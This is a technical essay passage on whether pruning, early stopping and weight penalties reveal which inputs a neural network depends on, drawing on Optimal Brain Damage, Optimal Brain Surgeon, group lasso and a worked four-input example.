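# Whether weight pruning, early stopping and regularisation reveal which input variables a neural network uses

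## What it means for a network to use an input, and what the three methods are for

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, called input variables or inputs, into a prediction. An input might be a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets by lowering the error on example data. Pruning deletes some of the weights, early stopping ends training before the weights fully fit the data, and regularisation penalises large weights. Engineers adopted these methods mostly to get smaller networks or better predictions. Some researchers also infer from the resulting weights which inputs the network uses, but whether this is justified depends first on what "uses" means.

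The simplest network in which the question is interesting has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a squashing function φ. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values plus a constant, so f(x) = v · φ(Wx + b) + c. The weight matrix W has one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. Column j, the weight group of input j, contains every weight applied to that input.

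If every weight in an input's weight group is zero, changing that input cannot affect the output. But an input can also have large weights and no effect on the output. For example, if two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same constant but opposite outgoing weights, their contributions to the output cancel, however large the incoming weights are.

### Four senses of "use"

A network *depends* on an input if changing that input alone can change the output. This is a yes-or-no property of the network, whatever the data. An input's *influence* is how much the output or the error changes when the input is changed or removed. *Relevance* is a property of the data: an input is relevant if it carries information about the target, whatever a given network does with it. A relevant input may still not be *needed once the others are present*, because they may carry the same information.

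Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate the last distinction in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* with the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor would need different importance scores to learn which biomarkers are associated with the disease and to learn whether measuring a particular one is necessary for the best possible prediction.

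One of their examples, with a network added, shows how all four senses differ. Let the target equal X1, and let X2 be X1 plus a little random noise. Suppose a trained network outputs X2 unchanged. It predicts well, depends on X2 and is strongly influenced by it. X2 is also relevant, but it is unnecessary once X1 is available. X1 is relevant and is required for perfect prediction, yet this network does not depend on it.

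An input can be relevant even if it carries no information about the target on its own. If two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when exactly one lands heads, neither coin alone carries information about the target, but together they determine it. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, extended this problem to five binary inputs, where the target is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. They then applied four definitions of relevance from the earlier literature. One made every input relevant, one made none relevant, and the other two made only X1 relevant. None captured the fact that a predictor needs X1 and either X2 or X4. They therefore distinguished two kinds of relevance. An input is strongly relevant if removing it reduces accuracy even when all the others remain (X1).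 It is weakly relevant if it adds information alongside some subset of the others, but not alongside all of them (X2 and X4). The term "relevant" on its own covers both kinds.

### Realistic data and possible data

Dependence, as defined above, covers any possible input, including combinations that never occur. This matters when inputs are redundant. Ewald and colleagues give a case where X2 is an exact copy of X1, the target is independent of both, and the model computes x1 − x2. On every real example the output is 0, and the expected squared error is 1. Replacing X1 with values from other, randomly chosen examples raises the error to 3. The model does depend on X1, and its influence measured this way is large, but the whole effect comes from points where X1 and X2 differ, which never occur in the data.

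Some statisticians regard this as simply a defect of the test. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the objection in its title, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such methods flawed and propose replacements that stay closer to the data. Whether it is a defect depends on the question. Impossible patients are irrelevant to someone studying the disease, but they can matter to someone studying what the network computes, because the weights determine its output for those patients too and a faulty sensor may one day produce such a record. For finding which inputs a network uses, the wider sense seems the better default, provided one says when an effect appears only on unrealistic data.

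### Direct tests

Several tests measure dependence or influence without using the size of the weights, so they can be used to check conclusions drawn from the weights.

An ablation test replaces one input of a trained network with a fixed value, such as the input's mean, and measures the change in output or error. In *Skeletonization*, an early pruning paper, Mozer and Smolensky similarly defined a unit's importance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Calculating this exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative instead.

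Shuffling is a form of ablation that replaces an input's value with its value from another example. This preserves the input's distribution but breaks its connection to every other variable. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input for its accuracy. An input with a ratio of 1 can still be relevant to the target. For example, it might affect only the target's spread, in which case a network that minimises squared error can ignore it and still be optimal.

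Two variants test whether an input is needed. One shuffles the input only among values that are plausible given the other inputs, and the other retrains the model without it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proves that under squared error the two measure the same quantity in the ideal case, and that when two inputs are redundant, both methods give each input a score of zero, whatever the coefficients. Zero is the correct score for need but would be badly wrong as a measure of dependence.

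The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input moves slightly from its value in a given example. In the one-hidden-layer network, it is a sum over hidden units, where each term is the product of a first-layer weight, the slope of the squashing function and the outgoing weight. The first-layer weights alone therefore do not determine the gradient. An input with zero gradient at one example may still affect the output at other input values.

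Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to build an attribution map, a score for each input of one example. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected output changes when each is added. This requires a rule for filling in the inputs not yet added, which raises the dispute about realistic data again. The interventional rule fills them in without regard to the inputs already present, while the observational (or conditional) rule uses values that tend to accompany those inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, scored zero under the interventional rule but still got credit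 under the observational rule, because it correlates with inputs that the model did have.

Chen and colleagues think each rule is useful for some purposes. For loan applicants, changing the inputs that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that the observational values ranked highest. In a simulated search for 40 causal genes among 1,000, the observational ranking found more of them. Researchers still disagree, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends the interventional rule almost everywhere and another that prefers the conditional one for risk management. But a model does not use an input it never receives, so on the narrower question of which inputs a model uses, the body mass index result decisively favours the interventional rule.

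### What the three methods are for

Pruning sets chosen weights permanently to zero, often followed by further training. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted networks that generalise better, learn from fewer examples and run faster. They tested pruning on a network that reads handwritten digits and has 2,578 free parameters. They ranked the parameters by the estimated rise in error from deleting each one and, with retraining, could delete about 60% of them with almost no change in performance. Explanation was a secondary aim in this literature. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, end their list of benefits with extracting rules "in some cases", but Mozer and Smolensky put understanding the network on a par with improving it.

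Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling. It is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, and its rationale does not involve which inputs the network uses. The basic method in Prechelt's *Early Stopping* is to set aside part of the training data, check the error on that part every few passes, stop when the error is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that previous check. Real error curves are bumpier than this method assumes. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began, so choosing when to stop involves a trade-off between training time and accuracy. Over 1,296 training runs, more patient stopping rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

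Regularisation here means adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the error that training minimises, again to limit overfitting. The most common form is weight decay, which penalises squared weights and so pulls every weight towards zero. Other penalties can set single weights, or all the weights from one input, exactly to zero. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved for a linear network that weight decay chooses the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, and that the right amount of it also reduces the harm from noisy targets. They then confirmed the benefit on a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words.

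### The disputed inference

The argument for inferring which inputs a network uses from its weights is that each method works against weights that do little to reduce the error, so a weight that is still large at the end must have been worth keeping. By this argument, the network uses the inputs with large surviving weights and does not use the rest.

The literature on these methods has encouraged the appealing idea that a weight's size shows how much it matters. Krogh and Hertz write that weight decay should stop weights from growing too large "unless it is really necessary". Reed and Marks write in their textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999) that weights not essential to the solution decay to zero and can then be removed. Le Cun and colleagues are more guarded. They accept that deleting small weights does the least harm, other things being equal, but they present their method as going beyond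 the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency".

The weak spot is the word "necessary". A weight may be necessary for low error given all the other weights, which is close to the fourth sense of use, but the conclusion concerns dependence or influence. The technical results also do not always concern inputs. Krogh and Hertz prove that weight decay suppresses "irrelevant components" of the weight vector, by which they mean directions in weight space that the training examples leave undetermined. Such a direction can involve several inputs, and suppressing it need not single out any of them.

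### A four-input example

A small example illustrates the difficulty. The target is y = x1 + x2 + x3, and all inputs have mean zero and unit variance. The input x3 is a near copy of x1, with correlation 0.99 (or exactly 1, where stated), x2 is independent of the rest, and x4 is pure noise. The error is half the mean squared error. The network is linear with no hidden layer, f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + w4x4, so each input's weight group is a single weight.

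Here x1, x2 and x3 are relevant and x4 is not. If the correlation is exactly 1, a network needs only one of x1 and x3. The weights (1, 1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0) all give zero error, as does any other choice with w2 = 1, w4 = 0 and w1 + w3 = 2. These networks give the same output on every realistic example but depend on different inputs. At correlation 0.99, only the first has zero error, but the other two have an error of just 0.01, compared with 2.49 for a network that always outputs zero. Their outputs differ mainly on unusual data. With x1 fixed, x3 has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so moving x3 alone by one unit is a change of about seven standard deviations.

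According to Fisher and colleagues, models that predict almost equally well may rely on entirely different inputs, and this is common. The three networks above have nearly the same training error, so which one training produces depends largely on the starting weights and on the pruning, early stopping or regularisation method used.

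## The case that pruning shows which inputs matter

Pruning sets weights exactly to zero, which makes it possible to prove that a network does not depend on an input. If pruning has deleted every weight from an input to the first hidden layer, changing that input cannot change the output, even for unrealistic combinations of input values. This holds for deeper networks too, provided that no shortcut connections remain from the input to later layers. An ablation test cannot give the same guarantee, because it covers only the examples and replacement values tried.

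A surviving weight proves much less, because the input may still have no effect on the output. If pruning deletes the outgoing weight of a hidden unit but leaves its incoming weights, an input whose only surviving weights lead to that unit has no effect. The cancelling pair of hidden units described earlier is another example. Even when the network does depend on an input, the effect may be too small to matter.

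If deleting an input's whole weight group, column j of W, changes the output on even one example, the network depends on that input. Deleting the column is arithmetically the same as fixing input j at zero, which would change nothing if the network did not depend on it. This argument fails for single weights. In the cancelling pair, deleting one of the two incoming weights breaks the cancellation and changes the output, although the network did not depend on the input beforehand. The case for reading inputs from a pruned network is therefore strongest for whole weight groups. The network cannot use an input whose group has been deleted, and if the deletion changed the output, the network depended on that input before.

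### How pruning methods choose weights

In magnitude pruning, the simplest method, one trains the network, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, retrains, and repeats. Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann, in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, state the assumption behind it, that training naturally pushes irrelevant weights towards zero. Their artificial data would have been well suited to testing this, because in some of their tasks only three or five of the ten inputs affected the target. But they ranked the methods by error on new data, so the results show that pruning helps prediction when there are irrelevant inputs and leave open whether it removed those inputs' weights.

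Le Cun and colleagues replaced size with an estimate of the removal cost, the rise in error when a weight is deleted. If the weights change by small amounts δw, the error E changes by approximately

δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and the second derivatives hᵢⱼ form a matrix H called the Hessian. At a minimum of the error the slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. Optimal Brain Damage also drops the last sum, because a full Hessian for a network of about 2,600 parameters would have had some 6.5 million entries. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so the estimated cost is h w²/2. A small weight can therefore cost more to delete than a large one, if the error curves sharply in its direction.

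The estimate is good for light pruning. In the digit-reading network, the sum of the predicted increases in error matched the actual increase until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been removed. Beyond that, the neglected terms mattered more. The formula is also valid only if training has reached a minimum. Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann (1996), in *Early Brain Damage*, showed that its predictions are wrong when training stops earlier, and added a correction, which is needed when combining early stopping with this kind of pruning.

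Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork's method, keeps the Hessian terms that link different weights. It calculates how much the error would rise if weight q were set to zero and all the other weights were adjusted to minimise that rise. The increase is w²/(2[H⁻¹]qq), where w is the value of weight q and [H⁻¹]qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The same calculation gives the changes to the weights, δw = −(w/[H⁻¹]qq) H⁻¹e, where e is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. When H is diagonal, the formula for the increase reduces to the one in Optimal Brain Damage. If the diagonal entries are also equal, ranking weights by this increase is the same as ranking them by size. Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined.

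Hassibi and Stork compared the three rules on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Each rule deleted a different weight. When the weight was chosen by size or by Optimal Brain Damage, no amount of further training could bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusted the remaining weights, and the resulting network solved the task without retraining. When Hassibi and Stork trained the original network again from other starting weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted the right weight, while the two simpler rules sometimes did.

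The rules also differ on the two awkward cases above. If a hidden unit has lost its outgoing weight, both formulas predict that deleting its incoming weights won't increase the error, so those weights go next, whereas magnitude pruning may keep them indefinitely. For the cancelling pair, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting either incoming weight will increase the error, because deleting one alone would upset the balance. Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts almost no increase, because it moves the other weight by the same amount as it reduces the first to zero. The two weights therefore continue to cancel, and the useless input drops out. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to infer from the surviving weights which inputs the network uses.

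### The four-input example

In the linear network with weights (1, 1, 1, 0), the target is x1 + x2 + x3, and the correlation between x1 and x3 is 0.99. The network's Hessian, H, is the correlation matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so Optimal Brain Damage estimates that removing any one of the weights of 1 would increase the error by 0.5. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ for x1 and x3 are 1/(1 − 0.99²), about 50.25, so Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates that removing either input's weight would increase the error by 1/(2 × 50.25), or about 0.01.

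| Input | Weight | Cost, other weights fixed (Optimal Brain Damage) | Cost, other weights adjusted (Optimal Brain Surgeon) | Weight once x3 is gone | Adjusted cost once x3 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | none |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method removes the noise input x4 without raising the error. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage then rank x1, x2 and x3 equally. If they happen to remove x2, the error rises to 0.5 and no amount of retraining lowers it, because no other input carries the same information. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes x1 or x3 instead. If it removes x3, it raises the weight on x1 from 1 to 1.99, which leaves an error of only about 0.01.

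Both formulas are exact for this network because its error is a quadratic function of the weights, but they measure different things. The 0.5 for x3 is the result an ablation test would give if x3 were fixed at its mean, so it measures influence. The 0.01 is the loss after retraining without x3, so it measures whether x3 is needed once the other inputs are present. The better pruning method is therefore a worse guide to what the original network was doing, because that network depended equally on x1, x2 and x3, and someone who looked only at the inputs left after pruning would miss x3.

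The effect of removing x1 also changes about two hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.98, although the data are the same. The effect of removing a weight depends on the network and the stage of pruning, so it is not a fixed property of the input.

### Pruning whole inputs

Pruning weights by group makes sense because the sound inferences concern whole groups. Cibas, Soulié and colleagues (1996) developed one such method, Optimal Cell Damage, from Optimal Brain Damage in *Variable selection with neural networks*. It estimates how much removing an input would increase the error by summing h w²/2 over all the input's outgoing weights. After training, the method ranks the inputs by this estimate and removes, in one step, the lowest-ranked inputs whose combined total stays below a threshold. It then retrains the network and repeats the cycle until performance on test data falls.

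Leray and Gallinari (2000), in *De l'utilisation d'OBD pour la sélection de variables*, objected to removing inputs in batches, because inputs that can each be deleted with little increase in error may not all be useless. In the four-input example, with the other weights adjusted, deleting either x1 or x3 raises the error by about 0.01, but deleting both raises it by 1.99, about a hundred times the sum of the separate increases. They therefore removed one input at a time and retrained the network before recalculating the effect of deleting each remaining input. They continued down to the last input, then chose the smallest set whose test error was statistically close to the best.

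On a standard artificial problem with 40 inputs, 19 of them pure noise, the pruning method removed all 19 and kept 11 of the other 21. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.6%. This is good evidence that pruning can remove irrelevant inputs, although eight other selection methods, including a classical statistical one, also removed all the noise. In another problem, 20 inputs formed four groups of five correlated inputs. The method kept seven, two or three from each of three groups and none from the fourth, and accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 90.6% using all 20. The discarded inputs were unnecessary, but many of them were correlated with inputs the method kept.

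In *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, Stahlberger and Riedmiller extend Optimal Brain Surgeon in the same way. Their algorithm calculates how much the error would rise if all of a unit's outgoing weights were deleted together and the remaining weights adjusted to compensate, so it accounts for the links between the deleted weights. They tested it on MONK-1, an artificial task with a known rule: the answer is yes if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth has the value 1. Unit-OBS never removed an input that the task required, and it could remove all the unimportant ones.

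The network had 17 input units, one for each possible value of the six attributes, and Unit-OBS left five. Five are enough because the first two attributes, with three values each, need only two units each (the third can be inferred from them), and the fifth attribute needs only one. A deleted unit may therefore carry information about the answer without being required, which makes it weakly relevant in the sense of John and colleagues. Ordinary Optimal Brain Surgeon reached 14 weights but kept six input units. Running it after Unit-OBS also gave 14 weights, with five input units. The smallest number of weights therefore does not determine how many input units remain, or which ones.

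The same happened with real medical data when Stahlberger and Riedmiller started with 21 measurements for classifying thyroid patients. Optimal Brain Surgeon kept eight and reached 98.5% test accuracy, while Unit-OBS kept seven and reached 98.4%, the same as the unpruned network. Both sets of measurements suffice for diagnosis, but they cannot both be the set that the original network used. *Optimal Brain Surgeon Variants for Feature Selection* compares three further versions on the MONK tasks, including one that removes only the weights between inputs and hidden units, and describes them partly by which inputs each preserves.

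### Do the surviving inputs predict well?

In *DANNP*, Alshahrani and colleagues (2017) report the broadest test, which ran a pruning tool they had built on 16 datasets with between 9 and 2,135 inputs. They used a faster form of Optimal Brain Surgeon that estimates separately how much deleting each weight would raise the error, then deletes a batch equal to 1% of the original weights. This saves a lot of computing time but reintroduces the problem with batches. They pruned until the validation error passed a threshold, dropped every input that had no weights left, and trained a network again on the remaining inputs. They scored the networks by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is low if a network does badly on either class.

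| Dataset | Inputs | Share kept | Score with all inputs | Score with surviving inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 2,135 | 2% | 92.58 | 94.20 |
| Transcription-factor pairs | 1,062 | 30% | 73.41 | 78.40 |
| Madelon (artificial) | 500 | 16% | 59.30 | 61.00 |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | 277 | 22% | 73.72 | 62.64 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 57 | 70% | 70.71 | 57.73 |

Across all 16 datasets, the score rose in eight, stayed about the same in four and fell in four. The prostate cancer result is impressive as compression, since the network used 50 inputs instead of 2,135, but the 1.6-point improvement is small, equal to roughly one or two of the 102 patients. The two large losses are harder to attribute to chance, and they show that an input can matter even when the estimated effect of removing it is small.

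A separate comparison by Alshahrani and colleagues suggests that part of the loss on promoters came from retraining rather than from missing information. They scored the pruned networks directly, without dropping inputs and training again. On the same promoter data, the pruned network, with about 95% of its weights removed, scored 78.85, against 76.69 for the full one. The baselines differ between the two experiments, so they can be compared only roughly.

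The Madelon result counts against the claim that the inputs that survive pruning are the relevant ones. Only 20 of the dataset's 500 inputs are informative, and the rest are noise. Pruning kept about 80, so at least three quarters of those it kept were noise. The score still rose slightly, so a network can evidently do a little better with fewer inputs even when most of them are noise.

The experiment tests whether a newly trained network predicts well from the inputs that survive pruning. It does not test which inputs the unpruned network used. That would require shuffling the inputs that pruning later removed and checking whether the unpruned network's output changed. Alshahrani and colleagues did not do this, and did not need to, because their stated purpose was to select useful inputs. They also checked the selections with a naive Bayes classifier, to avoid favouring inputs that suit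 neural networks. Pruning beat seven established selection methods on two datasets when they kept at least the top tenth of inputs, did worse on three, and was comparable on the rest.

### From deleted columns to pixels and colours

In *Induced Feature Selection by Structured Pruning*, Hubens, Delvigne and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to images. They pruned whole columns of the first weight matrix, starting with those that had the smallest sums of absolute weights, and removed the pixel corresponding to each pruned column from every image. They then trained a new, dense network on the remaining pixels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on a quarter of the pixels reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for one trained on half.

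On greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 41.7% with a quarter of the pixels removed to 42.6% with three quarters removed. The pixels removed between those two points were clearly not needed, but the improvement suggests that the larger network was using them. If it had ignored them, it should have done about as well as the smaller one. More likely, it depended on them and fitted noise as a result.

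The surviving pixels lie mostly in the middle of the image, which makes sense for MNIST because the borders are usually blank. But the blank pixels also show why pruning is a poor guide to which inputs the original network depends on. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its weights never affect the training error, and gradient descent without a penalty leaves them at their random starting values. Pruning can remove that pixel without reducing accuracy on ordinary digits, even though lighting it up would usually change the unpruned network's output.

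Deleting first-layer weights in a convolutional network can remove a colour channel but not an individual pixel, because the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Hubens and colleagues found that blue was always removed first, and that when they removed two channels, the second was usually red. One such network, ResNet18, was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 with one channel removed (94.6%) as with all three (94.5%). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7% with one channel removed and to 70.2% with two. The experimenters set the proportion to delete in advance, so the number of pixels or channels left doesn't show how many the task requires.

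More recent methods remove inputs during training instead of afterwards. *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) describes NeuroFS, which repeatedly drops input units, lets some return, and ranks them by their summed absolute weights. *EntryPrune* (2024) restricts the changing, sparse connections to the input layer and keeps the rest of the network dense. *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (2024) ranks inputs by attribution scores summed over training instead of by weight size. All three aim to find a small set of inputs that predicts well. Some of the newest work examines a network's internal features instead of its inputs. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) selects neuron activations, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies which learned internal features survive in pruned language models.

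### Learned gates and importance scores

Zhang, Tao and Zhang (2023) make the most explicit recent claim that a pruned network reveals its important inputs, in *Neural Network Pruning by Gradient Descent*. They give each weight an on/off gate with an adjustable probability of being on. Before each pass through the network, they draw a 0 or 1 for every gate and multiply the weight by it. Random draws like these normally block gradient descent, so they use Gumbel-softmax, which approximates the draw with a smooth function and lets training adjust the probabilities along with the weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the difference between the share of gates that are on and a target share. The method doesn't need a separate formula to estimate how much removing a weight would increase the error, because the gates and weights adapt to each other throughout training.

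On MNIST this left 404 weights with an accuracy above 94%. The paper gives the retained share as both 0.15% and 1.5%, but 0.15% is correct. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, so it started with 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. At least 380 of the 784 pixels have no weights left, even if all 404 remaining weights are in the first layer and each belongs to a different pixel. The guarantee about deleted columns applies to those pixels.

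For the pixels that remain, Zhang and colleagues propose an importance score. Their hypothesis is that in a sufficiently pruned network every remaining weight matters, so importance can come straight from the weights without further tests. The score of unit i for unit j in the next layer is

F(i, j) = |W(i, j)| / Σₖ |W(k, j)|,

which is the weight from i to j as a share of all the absolute weight arriving at j. Applying this layer by layer gives each input a share of the importance for each output. Because the formula ignores signs, an input whose effects cancel still gets credit, and whether absolute weight measures influence in the first place is a question of its own.

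The score also depends on the arbitrary choice of which input to prune. In the four-input example, x1, x2 and x3 each have a score of one third before pruning. If Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes x3, x1's score rises to two thirds and x2's stays at one third. If it deletes x1 instead, x3 has the score of two thirds. The three networks make nearly the same predictions, but x1's score is one third, two thirds or zero.

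Zhang and colleagues offer two checks. In small artificial tasks where they knew which inputs affected which labels, the connections left after pruning reflected those relationships, including inputs that affected no label. They also compared their scores with those of SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, on data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most of the paired scores were close to equal, which gives the formula some support. But they report no correlation coefficient and do not say whether the SHAP scores were for the pruned network or the original. If they were for the pruned network, the agreement shows only that the weights describe a very small network well. Agreement with SHAP scores for the original would be much more interesting, because it would mean that pruning had preserved how the network used its inputs.

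Zhang and colleagues' own MNIST maps give a reason to doubt that pruning shows which inputs matter. With 4% of the connections left, the important pixels form a cluster in the middle of the image. With 0.15% left, most pixels in that region are no longer important, and almost every important pixel is isolated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so one can represent the rest, and they call the pixels that stay important "pixel representatives". This uses the 404 remaining weights efficiently, but it also means that a pixel can be important at one level of pruning and unimportant at another, even though the digits and the task are the same.

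## The case that penalties on weights select inputs

Pruning usually starts from a network trained without regard to how many inputs it uses. A penalty can discourage the use of extra inputs during training, because a weight then stays away from zero only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. If the penalty acts on each input's weights as a group, an input that contributes too little ends up with weights that are all exactly zero, and the trained network provably does not depend on it. This is the best case for using weights to identify which inputs a network uses, but it holds only for penalties designed to act on inputs, which excludes ordinary weight decay.

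### Three penalties and how they shrink weights

Suppose the error as a function of a single weight w is ½(w − a)² plus a constant, where a is the value training would reach without a penalty. This form is exact for a linear network when the input has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the other inputs. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Weight decay adds the L2 penalty λw²/2. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives w − a + λw = 0, so

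w = a / (1 + λ).

Every weight shrinks by the same proportion. The L1 penalty adds λ|w| instead, and the solution is

w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every weight towards zero by the fixed amount λ and sets any weight already within λ of zero to exactly zero.

The two penalties differ near zero. The pull of the L2 penalty is λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so even a slight slope in the error stops the weight short of zero. The pull of the L1 penalty stays at λ until the weight reaches zero. In any finite sample, a noise input correlates a little with the target by chance. If chance gives it a = 0.02 and λ is 0.1, the L2 penalty leaves a weight of 0.018, while the L1 penalty sets the weight to zero.

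Group lasso penalises the length of each input's weight group, ‖wⱼ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in column j. If aⱼ is the column that training would reach without a penalty, and the error is again quadratic, the solution is

wⱼ = max(1 − λ/‖aⱼ‖, 0) · aⱼ.

This is soft-thresholding applied to the whole column. If the column's length is greater than λ, the column shrinks by λ and keeps its direction. Otherwise, every weight in it becomes zero. As *Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Neural Network Potentials with the Adaptive Group Lasso* (2023) explains, this works because a group's length is zero only when all its weights are zero.

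An L1 penalty on single weights can also set an input's whole column of weights to zero, but only by coincidence. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, point out that an input drops out only if all its connections reach zero together, which the L1 penalty does nothing to encourage. Suppose a noise input feeds 20 hidden units, and its unpenalised weights would scatter independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. An L1 penalty of 0.1 sets about 95% of such weights to zero, but it sets all 20 to zero only about 39% of the time. A group lasso penalty scaled to the size of the group, 0.1 × √20, removes the whole column almost every time, because the column's typical length is half the threshold. Without this scaling, a group lasso penalty of 0.1 would remove fewer inputs than the L1 penalty.

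Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, put an L1 penalty on the input weights of a recurrent network that classifies spoken digits, where each input is a frequency channel. Most weights went to zero, and 26 neurons lost all their input connections. But the remaining neurons kept broad, overlapping frequency bands that varied between neurons, so a channel that one neuron had dropped could still reach the network through another.

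### The four-input example with penalties

Let x3 now be an exact copy of x1, with the target still x1 + x2 + x3 and λ = 0.1. The error is ½(2 − w1 − w3)² + ½(1 − w2)² + ½w4², so w1 and w3 affect it only through their sum.

Weight decay gives x2 a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.909. It gives x1 and x3 a weight of 2/2.1 each, or 0.952, because an equal split minimises the sum of squares for any given total. The noise input x4 gets zero only because the calculation assumes unlimited data. Weight decay therefore selects a single network that depends on both copies. The even split comes from the penalty, and any other split would fit the data equally well. The split also affects any importance score computed from the weights.

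The L1 penalty gives x2 a weight of 0.9 and requires w1 + w3 = 1.9, with neither weight negative, but it does not determine how the 1.9 is split. The pairs (1.9, 0), (0.95, 0.95) and (0, 1.9) have the same error and the same penalty, so the split depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm. Group lasso gives the same result, because each group here is a single weight. Adding a hidden layer would not determine the split either, since dividing one column of weights between two identical inputs in any proportion leaves the total length unchanged.

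At a correlation of 0.99 the tie disappears, and the L1 solution gives x1 and x3 weights of 0.95 each. But removing x3 and refitting the other weights raises the penalised error by only about 0.009, a difference that chance variation in a small dataset could easily reverse. x3 is still relevant to the target even if the L1 penalty removes it.

### How a network can evade the penalty

If the penalty applies only to the first layer, training can make it negligible without setting any column of weights to zero. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Dividing each ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by ten, and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten, reduces the first-layer penalty to a tenth but leaves the network's function unchanged. Training can repeat this rescaling indefinitely. With the S-shaped tanh function,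 the rescaling only approximately preserves the network's function, because small inputs keep each unit in its nearly linear range, but a nearly linear unit may be good enough for part of the task.

One remedy is to limit the size of all the weights. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, assume that every weight lies between −A and A for some fixed A. Another remedy is to penalise the later layers too. Dinh and Ho cite a method by Feng and Simon that combines a group penalty on the first layer with a sparsity penalty on the rest.

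Weight decay can produce exact zeros when it applies to both layers of a ReLU network. For a fixed contribution from a hidden unit to the network's output, the penalty is smallest when the vector of incoming weights has the same length as the outgoing weight. The penalty is then λ times the product of the two lengths, which behaves like an L1 penalty near zero and can remove the unit by setting all its weights to zero. The zeros then fill a row of W, which corresponds to a hidden unit, whereas removing an input requires a column of zeros.

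### When selection provably works

Selection consistency is the guarantee that, with enough data, a method keeps exactly the relevant inputs. The L1 penalty does not generally provide this guarantee, even for linear networks. Suppose the target is z1 + z2, where z1 and z2 are uncorrelated, and a third input z3 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but no effect of its own. If the network used only z1 and z2, the penalty would leave a residual of λ(z1 + z2). This residual would pull z3's weight away from zero with strength 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, while the penalty would pull it back with strength of only λ. So z3 gets a non-zero weight however many examples there are. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071. The penalty shrinks the useful weights too far, and the superfluous input partly compensates for the shrinkage. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using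 Group Concave Regularization*, describe the same fault in group lasso for neural networks.

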